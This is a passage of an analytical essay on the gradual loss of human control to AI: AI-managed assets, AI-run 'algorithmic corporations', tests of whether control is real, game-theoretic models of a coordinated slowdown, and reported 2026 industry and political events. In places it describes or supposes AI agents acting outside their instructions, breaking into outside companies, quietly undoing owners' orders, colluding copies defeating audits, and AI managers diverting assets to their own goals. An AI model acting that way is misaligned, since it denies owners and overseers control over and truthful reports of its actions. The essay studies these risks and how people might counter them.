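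Legal authority can also fail suddenly. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors demanded his return, and he was back within five days. The directors had the right to dismiss him, but much of the company's value lay in staff who could leave. If AI systems had been doing the staff's work, the result would have depended on whose orders the systems followed.

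### When AI manages the assets

AI managers could reduce the agency problem, in which managers serve their own interests instead of the owners'. Human managers often seek higher pay and prestige, but an AI manager would do so only if its training had produced similar aims. Owners could also test copies of it on invented cases, search records of everything it did and replace it within hours.

A reader of Millidge's essay argued that humans with competitive, well-aligned AI would probably keep most of the capital. They would be like aristocrats who owned a share of the capital and also had the same share of industrialists and workers fully devoted to enriching them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson goes further and suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because AI could pursue their aims more competently than they can.

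All of this requires AI that does what its owner wants even when the owner isn't watching. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their developers' instructions several times. Owners who can't rely on their AI managers would need ways to check them, but some familiar checks could stop working. An owner who distrusts a human manager can hire an auditor with different interests. If the auditor and the manager are copies of the same AI model, they may share faults, and replacing the manager with another copy wouldn't help.

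Millidge adds that AI managers would probably be smarter and faster than their owners, coordinate better with one another and run industries that the owners did not understand. He concludes that humans could pass the practical point of no return long before AI systems owned most of the wealth. This is plausible for owners who rely on a single source of advice, but less so for owners who can have competing systems from different developers check one another, unless those systems collude.

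Owners might also keep giving orders but lose the ability to form their own wishes. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to five-year-olds, whose parents can often change what the children want just by pointing out the consequences. The law partly protects children from adults who would exploit how easily they are swayed, and Kulveit thinks people may need similar protection from AI.

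The law also protects a child's money. A child who inherits a company can't run it, but a court can remove a trustee who steals from the child. If AI systems did the work of courts too, adult owners would need those systems to be independent of the ones managing their money.

### Whether AI-run companies could hold property

An AI system could get around its lack of property rights by running a company. Companies can own buildings and bank accounts, sign contracts and go to court in their own names. In Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are registered, directors must be human, so an AI system can't sit on the board, but the directors could approve everything it proposed.

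Other forms of company allow software a larger role. Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws that recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that US law might already let software control a limited liability company without any human owner. Someone would set up the company, write rules requiring it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that courts would let such a company survive.

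*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, which the company would need to make a contract or spend money. The manager could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. A public registry would let a bank check within a fraction of a second whether an agent had authority for a particular deal. Eventually, the law would require AI agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp.

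A-corps are meant to make AI systems answerable for harm, since a court can take an A-corp's money even though police can't arrest a program that exists in thousands of copies. Arbel and colleagues reason that AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the systems managing an A-corp would obey the law to avoid losing them. An A-corp that gave broad permissions to systems with conflicting goals would waste its assets and eventually fail.

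The human owner formally keeps the final say and could withdraw all the assets and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. This would let the leak that Millidge describes happen legally. Each owner might gain from the bargain while humans directed a shrinking share of resources.

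Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They answer that the profits of automation have to go somewhere, that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and that voters could limit their size or ban AI from critical industries. Taxes could return wealth to people faster than they lost it. But these measures depend on voters still controlling the state, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

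Human ownership of A-corps would have the same weakness. Kulveit points out that a property right is often an entry in a database that a state or company runs, and that it has value only if the state can and will enforce it. An owner whose A-corp refused to pay a dividend would need a court, a bank and perhaps the police to take the owner's side.

### How to tell when control is only nominal

Davidson argues that people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens, because a slow process leaves time to study it and respond. To do so, they would need evidence they could recognise early enough to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much these systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not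 whether they could take it back.

Counting how often people overrule AI would not show whether they still control it either. A board that never overrules its AI manager may be satisfied with it or unable to do without it. Similarly, British monarchs could have approved every law since 1708 because they liked them all. William IV's failure in 1834 is better evidence of lost control, because he tried to use a power and it did not work.

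People would therefore learn the most from attempts to use control against resistance. The owners of the imaginary investment firm could order their agents to sell a profitable holding against the agents' advice, then ask the bank whether the sale had gone through. They could move one fund to another developer's AI system, or withdraw much of the firm's cash. If all this worked, they would have effective control even if they rarely used it. They would have lost much of it if the agents quietly bought the holding back through another account, or if the owners could only find out what had happened by asking the agents.

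Governments could run similar tests. After an election, a new minister could change the instructions for an AI system that assesses benefit claims, and independent inspectors could check whether claimants received different decisions, not just differently worded letters.

Exercising control may also become more expensive long before it becomes impossible. Suppose that running the investment firm for a week without its agents costs 2% of a year's profit now and 40% ten years later. The owners could still do it, but they would have a strong reason not to. If the same cost rose across a whole industry, owners would be losing effective control even though they still held the same shares.

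## Whether the winners could agree to stop

The owners of the imaginary investment firm might notice that managing without their agents gets more expensive every year, but still be afraid to cut back because competitors who kept delegating would take their clients. An agreement among all the competitors to cut back would remove that fear. Tom Davidson expects that early winners who foresaw losing power would reach such an agreement. His critics, including one of Kulveit's co-authors, think the winners could foresee the loss and still fail to agree.

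### A small group with good advice

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks how competition would actually bring down Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies. They would be few, would have truthful AI to warn them, and would deal with one another for years, so each could punish a broken promise later. Governments can regulate their own companies, so the hardest bargaining would be among a handful of states. AI systems could also help them find acceptable terms.

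The leaders wouldn't need to be generous, since they would stop in order to keep what they had. Davidson also suggests that if they failed to agree, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed for them, then take charge of whatever the systems had won. This works only if the systems hand over the winnings, so it won't reassure anyone who doubts that AI would stay loyal to its owner.

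### A game for two players

Suppose two AI powers, A and B, choose in each round whether to hold back, keeping people in charge of important decisions, or to delegate those decisions to AI. The table uses invented numbers to show each power's share of total influence, with A's share first. If the two shares add up to less than 1, the rest has passed to AI systems.

| | B holds back | B delegates |
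|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.28, 0.52 |
| A delegates | 0.52, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.30 |

If B holds back, A gets 0.52 by delegating and 0.45 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 0.30 by delegating and 0.28 by holding back. Whatever B does, A gets more by delegating, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both delegate and get 0.30, though each would get 0.45 if both held back.

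Repetition can change the result. Suppose each player holds back until the other delegates, then delegates forever. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Holding back forever is worth

0.45 ÷ (1 − *w*)

while cheating brings 0.52 once and 0.30 in every later round, which is worth

0.52 + 0.30 × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Holding back is at least as good as breaking the agreement if *w* is at least (0.52 − 0.45) ÷ (0.52 − 0.30), or about 0.32. Players who care about the next round only a third as much as the present one would still keep the agreement. Davidson means this result when he says that a repeated prisoner's dilemma allows stable cooperation.

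The calculation assumes that each player sees the other's move immediately. If cheating goes unseen for five rounds, the cheater collects 0.52 five times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes *w*^5 ≥ 0.32, so *w* has to be at least about 0.80. If a round is a year, a president with a 25% chance of losing office each year would fail this test, because influence next year can be worth at most 75% as much to the president as influence this year, which makes *w* at most 0.75.

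If a round is a month, an agreement can survive the same five-round delay in catching cheats. A monthly weight of 0.80 means valuing influence a year from now at only about 7% of influence today, and nearly everyone is more patient than that. An agreement therefore depends less on far-sighted leaders than on catching cheats within months.

Arms control treaties have differed in how quickly violations could be detected. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years. Western governments learned little about the programme until one of its scientists defected in 1989.

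Delegation to AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, because satellites can find a data centre but can't show whether officials still read the AI-written memos they sign.

### Why real agreements would be harder

Davidson raises many of the objections himself, in his strongest version of the opposing case. One is that if AI were used to check that a rival's AI will keep a promise, the inspecting AI would have to examine all the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse, fearing that the inspector might pass on its secrets, and could fairly point out that nobody had verified the inspector either. A stronger guarantee would be to put both countries' armed forces under AI systems that enforced the deal, but then people who had wanted to limit delegation to AI would be delegating on the largest scale.

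The group might also be much larger than a few dozen. Davidson's opposing case involves hundreds of senior staff, officials and company owners, and in a democracy many of the officials can block one another. If each party independently has a 95% chance of staying in an agreement for a year, and the agreement ends as soon as one leaves, a deal between two parties has about a 90% chance of lasting the year, while a deal among twenty has about a 36% chance. Some parties may also refuse a deal that would benefit them because they think the other side has behaved too badly. Davidson compares this to the conflicts between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine.

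Even if both parties are willing to stop, they have to agree on how to divide the gains. There is usually no clearly correct way to do this, as one of Kulveit's co-authors points out in a comment on Davidson's notes. In the game, the players have 0.90 between them if they hold back and 0.60 if they race. Any division that gives each more than 0.30 is better for both than racing, so A could demand 0.55 and leave B with 0.35. B might refuse out of pride, or because a smaller share now would weaken its position in the next negotiation.

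Another reader asked why truthful AI advisers would help when political leaders so often choose bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson partly agreed, and he thinks AI advisers are less likely to give enough warning of a loss of relative influence than of a disaster that would kill everyone. This applies to early winners, who could lose control while they were still rich and comfortable.

Davidson still thinks coordination would probably be easier than his opposing case suggests, because he expects fewer people to hold the power. He may be right about the number, but having fewer people in power wouldn't solve the problem of inspection, which looks more serious to me.

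### Delegation that nobody can undo

In the game, a cheater loses its advantage once the other player retaliates, but a real cheater might keep a head start. Suppose that after both have delegated, the cheater settles at 0.40 and the other at 0.20. The weight on the future needed to keep the agreement then rises from 0.32 to 0.07 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.58. If the cheating also goes unseen for five rounds, it rises to about 0.90. If the cheater settles at 0.45 or more, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement.

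Mistakes also do more damage when delegation is hard to reverse. If players could reverse it easily, B could answer a suspected breach by delegating for a few rounds and then return to the agreement, so a false alarm would mean a few bad rounds for both. But a ministry that has dismissed its experts can't rebuild itself in a few months, so the first false alarm could end the agreement for good.

B might also hesitate to retaliate. Delegating would raise B's share only from 0.28 to 0.30, and B would lose its last chance to stay out. If A expects B to hesitate, A has less to fear if it cheats.

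### What happened in 2026

AI companies began to discuss this problem openly in the summer of 2026. On July 28, employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

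The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers put the share of employees who had signed at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. However, it asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown, and The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed. One OpenAI employee wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive, while another opposed stopping and promised to resist a permanent pause.

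The letter supports Davidson's point about foresight, because many of the people in the race, including some at the top, needed no superintelligent adviser to see where it might lead. It also supports his critics, because those people kept racing.

Companies sometimes acted alone. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI paused training its models in July after its agents had broken into outside companies. OpenAI was responding to an accident of its own, so the pause is weak evidence that a company would stop to prevent a slower loss of control.

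In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the letter and called for companies to slow down now, in three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two needed partners, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

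Within a week, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could look much like that. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

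In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together, which is what the subscribers were suing them over. The lawmakers thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, among other controls. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it created no legal duties. Amodei described it as "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

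Sacks was less pleased in November, when Amodei proposed turning such promises into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

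On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control.

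To agree on a limit, AI developers must first agree on how to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two rival states would have more reason to dispute the numbers than these two American companies, which had a friendly exchange and both said they wanted limits.

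The steps of 2026 look less impressive when sorted by whom they bound.

| Step | What it would do | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Develop tools for a later slowdown | Nobody |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like that of employees | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| White House accord | Add evaluators and board oversight | Nobody, legally |
| Amodei's November plan | Set legal limits on training and on AI that builds AI | Nobody unless Congress acts |
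| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Limit how far AI may exceed people | Nobody until developers agree |

Anthropic has also begun to follow part of Amodei's plan voluntarily. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, it applies a 14-day version of the proposed waiting period internally. The company can drop the rule whenever it likes, though outsiders with access to its training would at least be able to notice.

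That makes the evaluators the most useful of these steps for an agreement. In the game, an evaluator who reported a breach within weeks could bring the required weight down from 0.80 towards 0.32. Doing this for a whole industry would require evaluators at every leading company, and doing it worldwide would require some arrangement with China. Amodei's November essay mentions one small start, a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

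Governments can also compel companies to stop without the companies agreeing among themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government had already suspended some Anthropic models under export controls and delayed the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This fits Davidson's view that companies are the easier part of the problem. But those measures dealt with particular models and left states free to race each other.

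All these proposals concern how fast companies develop AI, not how much people delegate to it. Even if development stopped completely, a bank could still hand its lending decisions to existing models. Slower progress would give people more time to set rules for such decisions, but they would still have to agree on the rules.

### Whom a slowdown would protect

Others shared Sacks's suspicion that the calls for a slowdown served those making them. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, and thought an unrestrained race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objected to letting the industry police itself.

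The suspicion is reasonable, because a general slowdown could preserve the ranking of companies at the moment it began, and a large developer can pay for audits more easily than a small one. In his September essay, Amodei presents it as a benefit of coordinated pacing that developers could improve safety without giving up commercial advantage. The companies also had a lot of money at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

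Self-interested proposals can still be sincere and useful. Davidson argues that the early winners would stop because stopping benefits them. Some of the proposed rules could also hurt the leader. A company with a much stronger model than its rivals would have to wait up to three months before using it to build the next one, giving the others time to catch up. Whether they did would depend on how the law defined "much stronger" and whether weaker companies had to wait too.

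An agreement could succeed and still leave most people without power. In the game, holding back gives the two players 0.90 of all influence and everybody else none. If a few companies and governments made such a deal, they might avoid universal disempowerment by making their own concentrated power permanent. The OpenAI statement says competition helps prevent concentrated power, which is a reason to involve more people than the heads of the companies in setting any limits.

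### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

The game also assumes that both players want to avoid losing influence to AI. A player that trusted its AI completely might not see this as a loss. When both players delegate, 0.40 of all influence passes to AI systems. If each player counted half of that as its own, because its AI would use it well, delegating together would be worth 0.50 to each. That is more than the 0.45 they each get by holding back, so they would have no reason to negotiate.

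Davidson has some sympathy for this view. He thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to truly aligned AI could be a grave mistake. But in his opposing case, people adopt such beliefs to excuse what they are already doing. It is hard to tell whether someone holds such a belief sincerely or because it is convenient, especially if they work for an AI company.

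The disagreement became public on November 25, 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and Axios stood by its report.

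In its statement five days later, OpenAI went further than Davidson would. It warned that humans might not be able to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, the players shouldn't count any of the 0.40 as their own, however well their AI behaves.

Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear at the extremes but would be much harder to apply to the investment firm, which handed AI its research, then its trades, then its choice of investments. Each step was a task, so an agreement that banned only government by AI would have allowed them all.

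## Whether early inequality leads to the later loss

If the few people who gain control early can't agree to stop, everyone could later lose it. The early inequality might have caused that loss, delayed it, or had nothing to do with it, and the order of events alone would not show which.

### Three kinds of continuity

Sometimes competition causes both the early inequality and the later loss. The imaginary investment firm dismisses its analysts because AI agents are cheaper, and its owners later stop checking the agents because checking is slow. If the firm had kept paying the analysts their full salaries after dismissing them, there would have been less inequality, but the owners would still have lost control.

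The first stage can also cause the second. Suppose only the analysts could have noticed that the agents had begun to choose bad investments. The owners then removed a safeguard for their own control when they dismissed the analysts.

The later loss may instead follow the earlier one without being caused by it. For example, a firm might replace its analysts with AI agents, and ten years later an AI system from another country might seize power over everyone, including the firm's owners. The seizure would have happened even if the firm had never used an agent.

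To tell these cases apart, we can ask whether everyone would still lose control if the gains were shared equally. If so, inequality didn't cause the loss. If competition drives both the early inequality and the later loss, sharing money won't help the owners, but limiting competition might. If inequality causes the loss, protecting workers also protects owners. The two stages can be connected in more than one way at once, and we can't tell from any one connection alone what kind of wrong each stage involves.

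### Whether inequality speeds the loss

One objection to gradual disempowerment is that the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this influence can just as easily harm people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies that replace workers with AI could likewise spend some of their gains on changing laws and opinions, which would let them replace more workers and gain more. Nobody has to plan this, since AI companies already have a reason to oppose regulation that could reduce their future profits.

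Meanwhile, the people who might object lose leverage. Machines can replace strikers, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people, states, companies and AI, adds that software that manages each worker separately breaks up groups that used to bargain together. People can still vote, but persuading them may get cheaper. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling elite that pays to change public opinion. If 48% of people already support the elite's policy and a majority decides, the elite need only persuade a little more than 2% of the public.

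These arguments explain how inequality could reinforce itself, but not how the winners would later lose power. In the model, the elite gets the policy it wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that concentrated power is not yet permanent disempowerment. Anyone who expects the first to lead to the second has to explain why the available ways of correcting mistakes would fail.

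Early inequality might lead to the later loss because the winners relied on people they had weakened. A journalist or union that investigates a company for the public's sake may also show its shareholders that the company's AI has gone wrong. Owners who used their wealth to silence such critics could later miss a warning they needed.

Everyone might also come to depend on the same few systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model use that companies buy through programming interfaces. That market share benefits these early winners, but it also means that one fault could affect thousands of companies, including very rich ones. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require developers to vary how they train AI, so that the systems don't all have the same goals.

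Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains more fully how early harms could add up to a catastrophe. She distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms worsen one another until society can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. AI-made propaganda and mass surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions and in one another. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.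 Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Inequality plausibly matters in this scenario, because many people are already poor and angry when the power fails. But Kasirzadeh combines economic trouble with four other kinds of harm, so the scenario can't show whether a more equal society would have recovered. It also ends in collapse, not in a working economy that nobody can control. A collapse might end people's dependence on AI, since data centres need electricity.

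Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the world is now so interconnected that a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. Her answer explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that AI's existing effects on power could be risk factors, meaning conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without being catastrophes themselves. In 2021, for example, Australia proposed a law to make large platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Companies that can put such pressure on a government over news could also do so over safety rules.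 However, the two sides reached an agreement and Australia passed an amended law, so the government's power was limited but still substantial.

A different mechanism is policy myopia, the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slow dangers. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI could turn this familiar weakness into a permanent loss of control. For example, a finance ministry might use an AI system that ranks problems by how much attention they attract, and keep moving its forecasters to the latest emergency until they quit. The ministry would then rely on the system even more and have no one left who could challenge the values the system's designers gave it years earlier.

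In Sahoo's simulation, people pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as a formal way to contest AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures are simulated rather than observed in real governments, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

Policy myopia could also develop in an equal society. Inequality makes it worse only if the rich use their money to decide which problems get attention or to block reforms. Sahoo takes this possibility seriously and proposes restricting companies' political speech and giving prevention agencies budgets that can't be diverted to crises.

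No one has yet compared countries that adopted AI at a similar rate but shared the gains differently, which would be the best test of whether inequality speeds the loss. If the rich in the more unequal countries later found it harder to change what their AI systems did, inequality would be a likely cause. There is better evidence that gains in power can reinforce themselves. For example, Chinese local governments bought facial recognition and then faced less unrest, but their officials have not lost the power they gained.

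### Whether inequality protects the winners

Inequality could instead prevent the later loss. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson found it hard to argue that a small elite would lose power after everyone else had, partly because so few people would need to agree. A secure elite would also have less reason to race to automate. A company without rivals can keep its human reviewers, and a government that fears no other state can automate its army slowly.

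There is some evidence that security makes people compete less hard. In the 1980s, many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers more difficult. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) found that managers protected by these laws paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones.

But when only a few hold power, they aren't necessarily secure. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only two superpowers, and by the mid-1980s they together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. In 2026 a handful of companies lead in AI, and several of their chief executives say that to slow down, they need others to slow down too. Inequality that puts a few companies ahead has therefore not removed the pressure to race.

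Even a ruler without rivals would have a strong reason to replace their soldiers and officials with AI, because those people would be the greatest remaining threat. Once they were replaced, nobody inside or outside the government could easily step in if the AI went wrong.

Suppose each group that holds power has an independent 10% chance of permanently losing control of its AI. If one group holds all the power, there is a 10% chance that everyone loses control. If five groups hold it, there is about a 41% chance that at least one loses control, but only a 0.001% chance that all five do.

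| | One group holds power | Five groups hold power |
|---|---|---|
| At least one group loses control | 10% | 41% |
| Every group loses control | 10% | 0.001% |

Whether concentrating power is safer therefore depends on whether one group's loss of power causes the others to lose theirs. If a state that stops checking its AI can outcompete all the careful ones, a single failure may be enough to cause a loss for everyone, so having fewer groups is less dangerous. Having several is much safer if the careful states can carry on regardless. Someone who thinks competition will make everyone lose power has a reason to expect some protection from inequality, however unfair it is.

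The clearest support for this claim would be an AI developer or state that pulled far ahead of its rivals and then used its lead to restore human checks, but so far the leaders have mostly used their lead to stay ahead.

### Whether inequality provokes resistance

Both claims treat most people as bystanders. Jedlička faults Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for doing the same. He traces the mistake to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

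People act on what they believe, whether or not it is accurate. If enough customers think their bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, Jedlička argues that whether the public blames AI for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Such beliefs become powerful when people organise around them. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

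Jedlička imagines two opposing camps. "AI-loyalists" would include people who build AI systems or work in firms that depend on them. "Anti-AI radicals" would include people who have lost their jobs or independence. Personal relationships with AI could widen the split, since some people would grow attached to AI companions while others would resent systems that restricted their choices.

The outcome could also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock, while China's government can control both the technology and the public debate about it. He therefore expects several futures, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss.

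Jedlička calls a large enough reaction a social singularity, an upheaval that happens because people expect a technological singularity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding. The social singularity could come first and even prevent the technological one, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

He doesn't claim that resistance will succeed, and he leaves it to future research to work out when it is likely to succeed or fail. A government that crushes a revolt may be stronger for decades afterwards, and societies that corrected past mistakes may not correct this one. His historical examples are mixed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers were more successful, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded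 that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

Jedlička's criticism is most convincing for the period before governments have the AI surveillance and automated forces that Kulveit and colleagues expect would defeat any uprising.

The US elections of November 2026 are a large early test. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham keep a Senate seat in South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports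 that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) adds that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had pro-AI records. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who won had similar records, since the party generally favours data centres. The cost of living, corruption and President Trump's popularity were also major issues in the election.

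The election was also partly a contest between two networks funded by AI money. Public First, a rival to Leading the Future, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Most Republicans supported by either network lost. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

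The results show that voters can still defeat candidates backed by a lot of AI money, but not that they could do so against much more. The $79 million was less than a tenth of one percent of the annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July. The groups can also change tactics, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported before the vote that they were doing so in response to hostility from both parties. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, which may win goodwill from future lawmakers even if it changes no results.

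Votes against data centres are also more likely to redirect AI than to stop it. A developer can build in another town, and none of these votes would stop an insurer from letting an existing AI system decide claims.

Lawsuits have had mixed effects. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, so the authors gained money but little control. Job applicants have challenged delegation more directly. They allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against older people, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed them to sue as a group. Lawsuits can also discourage restraint, as when subscribers sued AI companies in September 2026 over their support for a slowdown.

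Workers have won clearer limits. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and their union won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. This is good evidence that organised people can limit delegation. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, another strike would hurt the studios less, and graduates who never get a first job can't strike.

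The claim that inequality provokes enough resistance to stop the process would need evidence that unequal gains led to protests, and that those protests led to lasting limits on what people hand to AI. The Hollywood strike is the closest example, though the writers were mostly trying to prevent future losses. Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete, but it is still unclear whether people will secure lasting limits while they have the leverage to defend them.

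### Whether redistribution would help

If inequality contributes to the later loss, sharing the gains is an obvious remedy. It could remove much of the poverty and anger in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would protect people's influence. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, as an oil state does. People would also depend less on the market and more on the state, which could threaten to stop paying them.

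Redistribution might also fail to address other causes of the loss. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for the transition to an economy in which AI does all the essential production, research and decision-making. If competition has already pushed people out of that decision-making, equal incomes won't restore their role in it.

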